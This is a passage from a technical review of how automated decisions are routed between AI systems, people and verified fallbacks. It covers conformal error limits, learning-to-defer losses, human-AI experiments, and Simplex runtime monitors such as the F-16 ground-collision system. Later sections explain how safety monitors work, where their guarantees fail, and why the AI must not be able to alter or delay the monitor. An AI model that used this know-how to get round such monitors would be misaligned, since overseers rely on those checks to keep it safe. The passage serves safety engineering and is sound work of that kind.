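The limit set in conformal risk control holds on average over both new cases and the possible samples of held-out cases, so a company with an unlucky held-out sample may exceed it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the procedure on images of growths in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the average share of a growth that the system missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the images into held-out and test sets, the mean was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points. Many divisions must therefore have exceeded 10%, although some of the variation comes from having only 781 test images.

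*Learn then Test* is closer to what a regulator would want from one company. With the 5% setting, at least 95% of companies that followed the procedure would either get a threshold that keeps the error rate within the limit or find that no threshold passes.

Neither method guarantees that the risk for a particular patient is at most 2%. The 19 errors might all be among 60 women who could be pregnant. The company could set a separate threshold for these women, but it would need enough held-out cases from the group. With a 2% limit, conformal risk control needs at least 49, because it adds one case and counts it as an error, which makes one error in 50 even if the system made none. *Learn then Test* needs at least 149 cases that the system decides without an error, if the company accepts a 5% chance of choosing a threshold that exceeds the limit. The company may never collect that many cases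 of a rare combination, such as pregnancy with kidney disease.

### Error limits for language models

Much of the work in 2026 tries to extend the average promise to selective risk, mainly so that companies can limit errors among the answers a language model actually gives. With a 2% limit, each wrong answer adds 0.98 to a running total and each correct one subtracts 0.02, so it takes 49 correct answers to offset one error. The limit holds if the expected total is zero or less. Choosing the lowest threshold at which the total on held-out data is zero or less favours thresholds where the total was low by chance. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which a recently published rule of this kind exceeds its limit.

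*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that the damage depends on how far the threshold moves when one held-out case is removed. If it moves at most three places in the ranking on average, with 999 cases and a 2% limit, the allowance needed is about 0.6 percentage points. Angelopoulos adds this directly to the selective risk, but the algebra in Wang and colleagues shows that it must first be divided by coverage, the share of cases the system decides. A system that decides 60% of cases could then have a selective risk of 3%, and one that decides 10% nearly 8%.

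Wang and colleagues avoid this allowance by starting from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and lowering it only slightly. Their method brought useful gains on some question-answering tests, but it can lower the threshold very little when the error limit is strict. If the safe threshold covers half of all requests with 1% errors, and the limit is 2%, a company with 999 held-out cases can look only two cases further down the ranking. Even with unlimited data, it could add only about 0.5% of all requests. A company that can accept a small chance of being misled would probably do better with *Learn then Test*.

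Kotte used tests of that kind on six language models, with error limits from 5% to 20%. The most powerful test found an acceptable threshold in only 80 of 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and limit. None of the 80 exceeded its limit on the test data. Most of the others failed because the models were wrong far more often than the limit allowed. These were open models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones should pass more often because they make fewer errors.

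### What an error limit leaves out

Regulators can check compliance with an error limit by having physicians review a random sample of automated renewals and counting the mistakes, without deciding how to value an injury to a fetus. Checking whether a company has minimised expected cost is much harder, because the answer depends on the costs the company assumed.

But the simple limit treats all errors alike, so 19 patients with mild dizziness count the same as 19 injured fetuses. It also applies the same threshold to the man on metoprolol and the woman who might be pregnant.

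The company could weight the loss, counting a severe error as 1 and a mild one as 0.1. The limit would then allow 19 severe errors or 190 mild ones in 999 held-out cases. But choosing the weights reopens the argument about how bad each kind of error is. The company can avoid this by setting a separate limit for severe errors, finding a threshold for each limit and using the higher one. If severe errors may affect at most 0.1% of requests, the system must make none in the 999 held-out cases, and with fewer than 999 cases no threshold could pass.

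Like any threshold, the limit also implies how many reviews the company will do to prevent one error. In the table above, lowering the threshold from 0.94 to 0.93 would automate 20 more requests and add one error. Keeping it at 0.94 therefore takes 20 physician reviews to prevent one error, or more than 20 per error prevented if physicians sometimes miss it. The 2% limit is too strict if an error is only ten times as bad as a review, and too loose if it is a thousand times as bad.

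### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

All these guarantees can fail if new requests differ from the held-out ones, as they did at the clinic where kidney deterioration was ten times as common. Using the system can also create such a difference. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, call exchangeability a fragile assumption, partly because people change their behaviour as they learn what an AI does well. Patients who discover that a certain answer sends them to a physician's queue might stop giving it.

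How far the joint error rate can rise depends on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the old and new populations. If the new request comes from a different clinic, independently of the held-out ones, the rate can rise by at most this distance. With a distance of 0.05, a 2% limit could become 7%. For more general changes, *Conformal Risk Control* gives a bound that adds up a distance for every held-out case. With 999 cases and a distance of only 0.001 each, that bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the error rate. The company seldom knows the distance.

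One repair is to reweight the held-out cases. If patients over 75 make up 10% of the held-out requests but 30% at the new clinic, each of their cases counts three times. This works if similar-looking requests are as likely to deserve renewal as they were in the held-out data, which isn't true at the kidney clinic.

Another fix is to keep adjusting the threshold, raising it after errors and slowly lowering it when errors are few. Noorani and colleagues apply this idea to a setting where a person proposes a set of possible answers and an AI system adds or removes some. Their method makes no assumption about how cases change over time, but it must be given the correct answer after each case.

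Kotte set fixed and adjusted thresholds on one dataset and tested them on another, where the models would have been wrong on at least 40% of cases if they had answered every case. With both kinds of threshold, the error rate exceeded a 10% limit on 14 of 16 transfers. The result for adjusted thresholds needs caution because the formula printed in the paper, perhaps because of a misprint, lowers the threshold after errors, which would make a model answer more often.

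A third method answers only while the evidence so far shows that it is meeting the limit. It never exceeded the limit on the same transfers, and on easier data it still answered between 65% and 97% of cases. But it needs the correct answer for every case, including those the system declined. Kotte proves that if a system learns the outcome only for the cases it answers, no method that ever answers can guarantee the limit under every possible change.

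The renewal service has the opposite gap in its information, because physicians judge the requests the system refers to them, but nobody judges the ones it renews unless the company pays for an audit. After opening at a new clinic, the company could have physicians review every request for the first few weeks and then use those cases to set a new threshold.

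## Giving each case to the judge more likely to be right

A company can meet an error limit on automated decisions whether its physicians get 1% or 20% of the remaining requests wrong. Under the third view, everyone's errors count, so the AI's doubt about a case matters only relative to how likely a person is to get the same case wrong.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 renewal requests are routine and 300 are complex. The AI decides 97% of the routine requests and 80% of the complex ones correctly, while physicians decide 94% and 90% correctly. The AI alone would get 919 requests right and the physicians alone 928. Giving the routine requests to the AI and the complex ones to the physicians would get 949 right.

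A well-calibrated system that deferred below 90% confidence would divide these requests the same way. But suppose another 100 requests come from patients whose records are largely missing. The AI gets about 60% of them right, and the physicians, who see the same gaps and are in a hurry, get about 55% right.

| Who decides the 1,100 requests | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The AI decides all | 979 | 89.0% |
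| Physicians decide all | 983 | 89.4% |
| The AI defers below 90% confidence | 1,004 | 91.3% |
| The better judge decides each kind | 1,009 | 91.7% |

No confidence threshold can get 1,009 right, because any threshold that defers the complex requests, at 80%, also defers the ones with missing records, at 60%. (Neither judge is much good at those, and a 14-day supply might be better than either.)

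### Training for the whole system's errors

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, named this approach learning to defer. They give a medical example in which a model is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse, so the model should make the diagnosis despite its doubts. Their method trains the model to minimise the errors of the model and the person together:

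$$\sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,L_i^{\text{model}} + s_i\,\big(L_i^{\text{person}} + \gamma\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the system defers case $i$ and 0 if it does not. $L_i^{\text{model}}$ is the loss if the model decides the case, $L_i^{\text{person}}$ is the loss if the person does, and $\gamma$ is a penalty for each deferral. If the person's loss is the same on every case, that loss plus $\gamma$ is a fixed penalty per deferral, as in Chow's setting. His reject rule therefore suits a reviewer who is equally good on every case.

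Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of criminal defendants, to predict who would reoffend. A second neural network played the judge. The researchers gave it an extra fact about each defendant, but made it unreliable on younger defendants by flipping its predictions for them 30% of the time. This judge was less accurate overall than the model, but the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone, because the system learned to defer mostly on older defendants. At every rate of deferral, the system was also more accurate than one trained without regard to the judge.

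The extra fact was whether the defendant had gone on to commit a violent offence, which is part of the answer. No real judge knows that, so the experiment shows that the method can identify where a judge is reliable, but gives little evidence of how much a court would gain.

### A loss that teaches a network when to defer

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when all errors are equally bad and deferral is free, the fewest errors come from deferring whenever

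$$P(M=Y \mid X=x) \;\ge\; \max_y P(Y=y \mid X=x).$$

$X$ is what the AI can see, $Y$ is the correct answer, and $M$ is the answer given by the person, whom this literature calls the expert. The left side is the expert's chance of being right on cases that look like $x$, and the right side is the chance that the AI's best answer is right. The expert may know things that are not in $X$, such as how the patient sounded on the phone. The rule is the earlier renewal threshold, $p > q - c/L$, with no review cost and with the physician's accuracy $q$ estimated separately for each kind of request.

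Counting errors gives a network little to learn from, since a small change in its settings usually leaves the count unchanged. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The network divides a total of 1 among all the answers, giving a share $p_k$ to each ordinary answer $k$ and $p_\perp$ to deferral. For a past case with correct answer $y$ and expert's answer $m$, the loss is

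$$-\log p_y \;-\; \mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp.$$

The first term falls as the network gives a larger share to the correct answer. In the second term, $\mathbb{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise, so a larger share for deferral lowers it only on cases the expert got right. On other cases, any share given to deferral leaves less for the correct answer.

With enough data and a flexible enough network, the share of each answer settles at its probability divided by $1+q$, and the share of deferral at $q/(1+q)$. The largest share therefore marks the best choice. If renewal is the likelier answer each time, the three kinds of request come out as follows:

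| Request | Renew | Refuse | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.500 | 0.015 | 0.485 | AI renews |
| Complex | 0.421 | 0.105 | 0.474 | Physician decides |
| Records missing | 0.387 | 0.258 | 0.355 | AI renews |

A company could instead train its AI in the ordinary way, train a second model to predict when physicians are right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this also leads to the best rule if the models are flexible enough, but they object to it for simpler models. For example, a model might only be able to separate "renew" from "refuse" with a straight line, when two groups of patients need different lines. If physicians are always right about the larger group, the model should ignore that group and fit the smaller one. A model trained without regard to the physicians would fit a compromise line and might do badly on both groups.

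This advantage should shrink as models become more capable. And a company that buys a finished model often cannot retrain it, so it has to use the two-model method anyway.

### Estimating the expert's chance of being right

The share for deferral, $p_\perp$, also gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy, $p_\perp/(1-p_\perp)$. For the complex requests this is 0.474/0.526, or 90%. But nothing in the training keeps $p_\perp$ below one half, and above one half the estimate exceeds 100%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained such a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the others. The network's estimate of the expert's accuracy was above 100% on 39.4% of the test images.

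The new method replaces the shared total with a separate yes-or-no estimate for each answer and for "the expert is right". Each estimate lies between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, and the new loss still leads to the best rule in the long run. The average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the older network with its estimates above 100% capped at 100%. Overall accuracy was about the same or better.

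An impossible estimate may do no harm if the system only has to pick the largest share. It is a problem if the company wants to subtract a review cost from the physician's estimated accuracy, or tell a patient how reliable the review is likely to be.

### Choosing among several experts

With several physicians, the best rule gives the case to the physician most likely to be right, unless the AI's best answer is more likely to be right. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* extended both losses to this case in 2023, but later work found that the extended versions can train badly. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows why for the loss with a shared total. This loss adds a term for every expert who was right, so a case that six of eight experts got right counts seven times as much as a case that none did. Training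 then concentrates on easy cases, where the choice of judge hardly matters.

Adding experts also narrows the gap between the shares. With one physician who is 90% accurate on complex requests, deferral gets 0.474 and renewal gets 0.421. With eight identical physicians, each gets 0.110 and renewal gets 0.098. Deferral is still the right decision, but a small error in training can now put renewal ahead.

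A recent fix gives credit only to the correct expert who already has the highest score. According to Montreuil and colleagues, this lowers the scores of the other experts who were right, so a rarely needed kidney specialist may stop being considered because a generalist started slightly ahead. Their method keeps one set of shares for the AI's answers and gives each expert a separate yes-or-no estimate. In their tests on two image collections and a forest-cover dataset, it was the only method that stayed stable as they added experts and always beat the AI alone. The inventors ran these comparisons themselves, but their explanation for the improvement is convincing.

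Experts also differ in cost. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) gives each expert a separate cost, so a system can choose a nurse over a cardiologist who is only slightly more accurate. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers the case where a company trains only the router, which assigns cases, and leaves the AI unchanged. It proves that if some router of the permitted kind would make no errors, minimising the loss it proposes finds an error-free router. Earlier guarantees often assumed that the router could take any form.

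### When physicians have little time

Both methods can add a penalty for using a physician's time. Madras and colleagues set it with $\gamma$, while Mozannar and Sontag use a penalty $c(x)$ that varies with the case. If an error has a penalty of 1, deferring to the physician is better only when the physician's accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than the penalty for their time, as in the earlier renewal formula.

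A limit on physicians' time has the same effect. Suppose the AI decides 75% of one half of the complex requests correctly and 85% of the other half, while physicians decide 90% of both halves correctly. Deferring a request raises the chance of a correct decision by 15 percentage points if it comes from the first half and by 5 if it comes from the second. If physicians have time for only 150 requests, they should get the 150 in the first half. Any charge between 0.05 and 0.15 selects exactly those requests, and deferring them adds 22.5 correct decisions on average.

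Chow's method for a fixed number of rejections would send the physicians the 150 least certain requests, which works much worse here. They would receive all 100 requests with missing records, losing 5 correct decisions, and only 50 of the complex ones, gaining 7.5. The net gain would be 2.5 correct decisions for the same amount of work.

### CoDoC and UK breast screening

*Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2023) describes CoDoC, a Google system that applies the idea to finished diagnostic models. For each past case, CoDoC needs the diagnostic AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy. It never uses the medical image. It compares how often the AI and the clinicians were right at different scores, and learns the range of scores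 in which clinicians did better. New cases in that range go to clinicians, and the AI decides the others.

In UK breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a further opinion settles disagreements. On past UK mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than this double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%.

These figures were calculated from retrospective data, using opinions that clinicians had recorded when they were reading every mammogram. They hold only if the same clinicians would do equally well when they saw just the deferred third or so, which only a prospective trial can check. CoDoC also treats all cases with the same score alike. If clinicians are better than the AI on dense breast tissue and worse on other tissue at that score, CoDoC cannot send them only the dense cases.

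### Automating, delegating and showing the AI's estimate

A system that defers can also show the person its probability estimate. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) works out when such a system should defer. Let $x$ be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and let $V(x)$ be the chance that a person who is told $x$ classifies the statement correctly. The AI alone is right with probability $\max\{x, 1-x\}$. If this is higher than $V(x)$, the system should decide, and otherwise it should delegate the case to the person.

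Whether to show $x$ on delegated cases depends on the shape of $V$. Suppose half the cases have $x = 0.4$ and half have $x = 0.6$. Showing the estimates gives an average accuracy halfway between $V(0.4)$ and $V(0.6)$, while saying "50%" every time gives $V(0.5)$. If $V$ is convex (curved upwards like a bowl), showing the estimates is at least as accurate. If people stop thinking once they see a confident estimate, $V$ may drop when $x$ is near 0 or 1, and a vaguer message may then work better.

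The researchers measured $V$ by asking 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. They saw estimates from GPT-4o, a language model that had no web access in this experiment.

$V$ was roughly convex. When the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they improved on the AI. But when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. Mostly they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was 50%.

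A second experiment tested five policies. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people see its estimate on the rest | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest unaided | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough estimates | 72.5% |
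| People decide everything unaided | 68.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI was worth doing, though it beat the AI alone by only 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases delegated to them added almost nothing, because within the uncertain range people's accuracy hardly varied with the estimate. All five results were within 1.6 points of what the researchers had predicted from the first experiment.

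A person who weighed the AI's estimate correctly would never do worse than the AI, so Agarwal and colleagues' rule would never automate a decision for such a person. It automates only where people overrule the AI too often. The rule ignores the time people spend on decisions, and counting that time would favour more automation. For renewals, the rule would send a request that the AI is 94% confident about to physicians only if, knowing the AI's estimate, they are right more than 94% of the time. We can't tell from the participants or GPT-4o whether physicians would be that accurate.

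### What the company needs to know about its physicians

To learn when to defer, the company needs past requests on which it knows both the physician's decision and the correct answer. The correct answer must come from a source other than that decision, such as later test results or a review panel. If the company counts the physician's decision as correct, the system will learn that deferring to the physician always gives the right answer.

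It also needs about 780 such requests with missing records before the difference between 60% and 55% is twice its standard error, assuming the AI's errors and the physicians' are independent. Once the service is running, the company has to keep sending physicians a random sample of the requests that the AI decides, to find out whether the physicians are now right more often than the AI.

The method also assumes that physicians will be as accurate in future as they were in the records. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) points out that the standard method assumes a fixed pool of experts, whereas a clinic's staff changes. The accuracy of those who stay may also change when their work does. Agarwal and colleagues criticise earlier designs for ignoring how the selection of cases people receive affects their beliefs and effort. In their experiment, 65% of all statements were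 true, but only 57% of those delegated without the AI's estimate were, so participants judged a different mix. How well people perform on deferred cases depends on the fallback as well as the routing.

Hidden information causes a different problem when the records show what happened after a treatment but not what would have happened without it. Gao and Yin (2025) give an example in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, worked out here for 100 patients whose records look identical. Fifty have a sign that only a doctor at the bedside can see, and they gain 2 units of health if treated and nothing if not. The other fifty gain nothing if treated and 1 unit if not. Doctors treat 40 of the first group and 10 of the second.

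The 50 treated patients gain 80 units in total, or 1.6 each, while the doctors' average over all 100 patients is 1.2. An AI given only the records would conclude that treating everyone brings 1.6 units per patient, and that it should take over from the doctors. Treating everyone would actually bring 1.0 per patient. The treated patients did better than that because the doctors chose them using information missing from the records.

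Gao and Yin's method assumes a limit, $\Gamma$, on how far hidden information could have changed the odds of treatment. For these patients the odds look even in the records, but they were really 4 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 4 in the second, so $\Gamma$ is 4. The method then assumes the worst case within that limit, in which each of the 40 treated patients who benefited represents only 1.25 patients and each of the 10 who did not represents 5. This gives 50 patients who benefit and 50 who do not, for an average gain of 1.0. That is below the doctors' 1.2, so the system leaves the patients to the doctors.

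In Gao and Yin's tests on loan applications and stroke treatment, the method did best when $\Gamma$ was right, and still improved on the baseline policy of treating no one when $\Gamma$ was too high. But these tests used simulated loan officers and physicians. The only test with real human answers used five people who labelled sentences as scientific or not, and the researchers created the hidden information by deleting some of the results.

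No one can determine $\Gamma$ from records of past treatment alone, so someone has to judge how much the doctors knew that isn't in the records. The renewal company could reduce the problem by having physicians write down what they learn from patients by phone, which would give the AI the same information.

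## Switching to a verified fallback whatever the AI's confidence

A driving system that chooses an action every tenth of a second makes 36,000 choices an hour. If each choice were 99.99% likely to be right, the system would still make three or four mistakes an hour, and it could not refer them to a person in time. Control engineers therefore ignore the AI's confidence and ask whether a simple controller they have already verified could still prevent an accident if the AI's next action were bad.

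### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and other engineers developed this idea in the 1990s under the name Simplex. At first they wanted a safe way to upgrade running control and radar systems. Factories had a similar problem. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted an improved process, although it had worked in a pilot plant, partly because the last change to the control software had halted production. The usual protection is to run copies of the software on several computers and follow the majority, but this doesn't help with upgrades, because a new version is outvoted if it runs on a minority of the computers, and a bug in it can bring down the whole system if it runs on a majority.

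Simplex instead uses two different controllers. The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the system, but nobody has proved it is safe. The safe controller does less, perhaps only bringing a vehicle to a stop, and engineers can prove what it will do. A monitor selects which controller is in charge at each moment.

The monitor's decision depends on which states are recoverable. A state, such as a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, is recoverable if the safe controller could take over there and be certain to avoid the danger. Let $R$ be the set of recoverable states, $x$ the present state and $u$ the action the AI proposes. Let $F(x,u)$ contain every state the system could be in up to the monitor's next check. The AI's action goes ahead only if

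$$F(x,u) \subseteq R,$$

which means that all those states are recoverable. Otherwise the safe controller takes over.

With this check in place, a system that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one. An action that passes the check leads to another recoverable state, and if one fails, the safe controller takes over while the system can still recover. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI chooses its actions, so it holds however bad the AI is. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer that balanced an upright pendulum. They invited the audience to insert bugs into the control software while it was running, and reported that the bugs could not make the balancing worse.

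Sha set out the general principle in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sometimes a monitor can check the answer itself. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of a fast sorting program that engineers cannot verify and a slow one that they can. The fast program is allowed only to rearrange the items in a list, and a simple check shows whether they are in order. If they are out of order or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list.

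A command to a machine often has no such check, but a monitor can still examine the state the command would lead to. The Boeing 777 applies a similar principle. Its normal flight controller is complex, and Sha explains that the aircraft should fly only in conditions that a simpler second controller could also handle. The second controller comes from the Boeing 747, which had used it for over 25 years.

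### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its safe controller brakes at 6 m/s², after a delay of 0.5 s. At speed $v$, the distance in metres that the car needs to stop is

$$d(v) = 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6}.$$

At 20 m/s this is 10 + 33.3 = 43.3 m.

The monitor has to act earlier than that, because it checks only every 0.1 s and the AI may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² in between. At that acceleration, the car would travel 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s in 0.1 s, and would then need another 44.1 m to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to the safe controller when the obstacle is about 46.1 m away.

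The AI's confidence appears nowhere in this rule, which can give the opposite decision to a confidence threshold:

| Distance to the obstacle | AI's confidence | Rule "act above 95%" | Simplex monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60% | Brake | AI acts |
| 45 m | 99.9% | AI acts | Brake |

At 100 m, even the worst action the AI could take in the next 0.1 s would leave plenty of room to stop. At 45 m, a rule that weighs expected harm would also brake if an error meant a crash and a crash were more than 1,000 times as bad as braking unnecessarily. But that rule would depend on the AI's 99.9% confidence being accurate.

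A monitor can wait a little longer before switching to the fallback if it checks the AI's proposed action instead of the worst possible one. If the AI proposes to brake gently, at 1 m/s², it can stay in control until the obstacle is about 44.9 m away.

### Correcting a single action

Handing over control may be a bigger intervention than the situation needs. A safety filter changes only the action that fails the check, and as little as possible. If the car is 45.7 m from the obstacle and the AI proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the filter reduces this to about 0.9 m/s², the highest acceleration that still leaves the car able to stop in time. But because this filter checks only one step ahead, the mildest safe action at the next check, 0.1 s later, is to brake at about 5 m/s².

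A shield works in a similar way when the AI chooses from a list of actions, such as changing lanes or staying in the same one. The shield removes any action that would break a rule, such as moving into an occupied lane, and the AI chooses from the rest.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that small fluctuations near the boundary can make a filter turn its correction on and off rapidly, which makes the motion jerky and wears out the machinery. Blending the two controllers' commands is smoother, but the commands may cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other right, the averaged command could lead straight into it.

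### Reducing needless switches

Engineers can rarely calculate the recoverable set exactly, so they use a smaller set of states that they can prove are recoverable. As a result, the monitor sometimes takes over when the AI could safely have continued.

Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce these needless switches for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. Whether the robot can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, and few states are recoverable on every bend. So they calculated in advance a separate set of recoverable states for each range of bends, and the monitor uses only the sets that apply to the path just ahead. They also gave the robot two safe controllers, one that drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, and another that drives at 1.5 m/s and usually returns to the path sooner.

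In 1,000 simulated runs with each setup, the researchers made the main controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. With both safe controllers available, the robot was on average 44 cm from the path when the monitor took over, compared with 41 cm with only the slower one and 39 cm with only the faster one. The robot never strayed more than 1 m from the path.

The guarantee failed on the real robot. In the simulation, which used the same equations as the proof, the monitor only had to predict one 0.05 s step ahead. With the same setting on the real robot, the largest deviation was more than 5 m in every setup and 11.4 m in the worst, against a limit of 1 m. The equations had left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. When the monitor predicted 10 steps ahead, the robot still broke the limit three times when it used both safe controllers. With 15 steps, or 0.75 s, it stayed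 within 69 cm.

The researchers then used a neural network, trained to imitate a human driver, to steer the robot along an urban track with a 12-step prediction. In three runs the robot stayed within about 41 cm of the path. Apart from the start and finish, the monitor took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most.

This is a good result for a small robot, but the researchers chose the prediction length by trial and error, so the evidence that the real robot is safe comes from a few tests. Predicting further ahead also makes the monitor take over earlier, so the robot loses some of the freedom that the new method gained. The simulations compared two safe controllers with one, so they don't show how many switches the separate sets for different bends prevented.

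### When the AI overlooks an obstacle

A monitor that gets its information from the AI will overlook the same obstacles as the AI. An earlier design, Perception Simplex, therefore has its own simple detector, which measures distances with a laser (lidar). According to Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, this detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

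$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the detection program.

This also limits how fast the car may go. Suppose $k$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.2 m. At 46.1 m, the detector is certain to find only obstacles at least 66 cm high. It is certain to find a 40 cm box only within 20 m, and the car can stop in that distance only at about 12.8 m/s or slower.

The lidar detector does not recognise lanes, so Perception Simplex may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the AI's estimate of where the lanes are. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but only eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane.

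Bansal and colleagues compared the designs in a driving simulator. They made a neural network overlook a stationary obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road, and ran each test ten times:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
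| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Neither safe design got past an obstacle in the car's lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. In a different simulator, the researchers had the monitor send the obstacle's position to the planning software, which could propose another path before the car reached the braking zone. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs.

Using the AI's lane estimates adds a risk. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds if only the obstacle detection fails. But if the lane estimate is also wrong, the monitor may treat an obstacle straight ahead as being in the next lane. Under their formula this added risk can be large, though they call it marginal. Suppose a lane error causes an accident 20% of the time, an overlooked obstacle causes one 90% of the time if the monitor fails to react, and a lane error keeps the monitor from reacting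 half the time. When a lane error and an overlooked obstacle occur together, the chance of an accident is 20% with Perception Simplex and 56% with Synergistic Simplex. The researchers treat lane and obstacle detection as independent, but in their test one neural network did both, so a single fault could affect both.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The controller that nobody can verify may also be a person. The F-16 fighter has an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) explains that most earlier systems only gave a warning and relied on the pilot to act. A warning does not help an unconscious pilot. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who blacked out in a turn at more than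 eight times the force of gravity. His jet fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor called on him to recover. The system rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it into a climb.

The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It has three requirements, in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft go out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
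2. **Do not interfere.** Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and fly in close formation without the system taking over.
3. **Prevent collisions.**

Preventing collisions is the system's lowest priority, so it should stay inactive if a pull-up would be dangerous or would disturb a pilot who is flying low on purpose. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system avoids needless pull-ups by waiting until the last instant when its manoeuvre can still prevent a crash. A pilot who is in control will usually have pulled up before then.

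Waiting this long leaves almost no room for further delay. The team that tested an early version let pilots override it at any time, because pilots insisted on final authority. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog of NASA as saying that a 0.3 s override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. A jet descending at 300 m/s would lose about 300 feet in that time. The system now in service still has a pilot override, according to Lockheed Martin.

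Airman Magazine reports that the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups in 103 test flights without a failure. This is strong evidence, but a system that fails on average once in 560 pull-ups would still have about a 5% chance of the same record. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, puts the total at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both counts are undated, and neither includes needless pull-ups or crashes that the system failed to prevent.

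### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee holds only if the engineers' model of the system is accurate enough. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a monitor designed for 6 m/s² will still switch at 46.1 m, and the car will hit the obstacle at about 10.5 m/s. The engineers could design for 4 m/s² instead, but the monitor would then take over at about 63 m, even on a dry road.

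Some systems are too complicated to model fully. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) calculated a recoverable set for a pendulum. For a rover, they instead used a safety envelope, which can set limits on its speed and distance from obstacles. Such limits are useful, but they don't by themselves prove that the safe controller can recover.

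Engineers also have to define the danger in terms the monitor can measure, such as height above the ground. A monitor that checks only for collisions would not catch an ambulance driving safely to the wrong hospital. The guarantee for Synergistic Simplex assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a child who runs into the road. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a Simplex layer around vehicles and robots that use large AI models, and lists writing the specifications among the open research problems.

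The safe controller also needs a safe state to bring the system to. For a car, that can be a stop, although the car may then block traffic. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so the F-16 system puts it on a safe course and returns control to the pilot.

Finally, the AI must not be able to alter or delay the monitor or the safe controller. Nesti and colleagues ran the neural network and the safety functions on the same chip, but in two virtual machines that a separate program kept isolated.

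### Candidates in medicine and software

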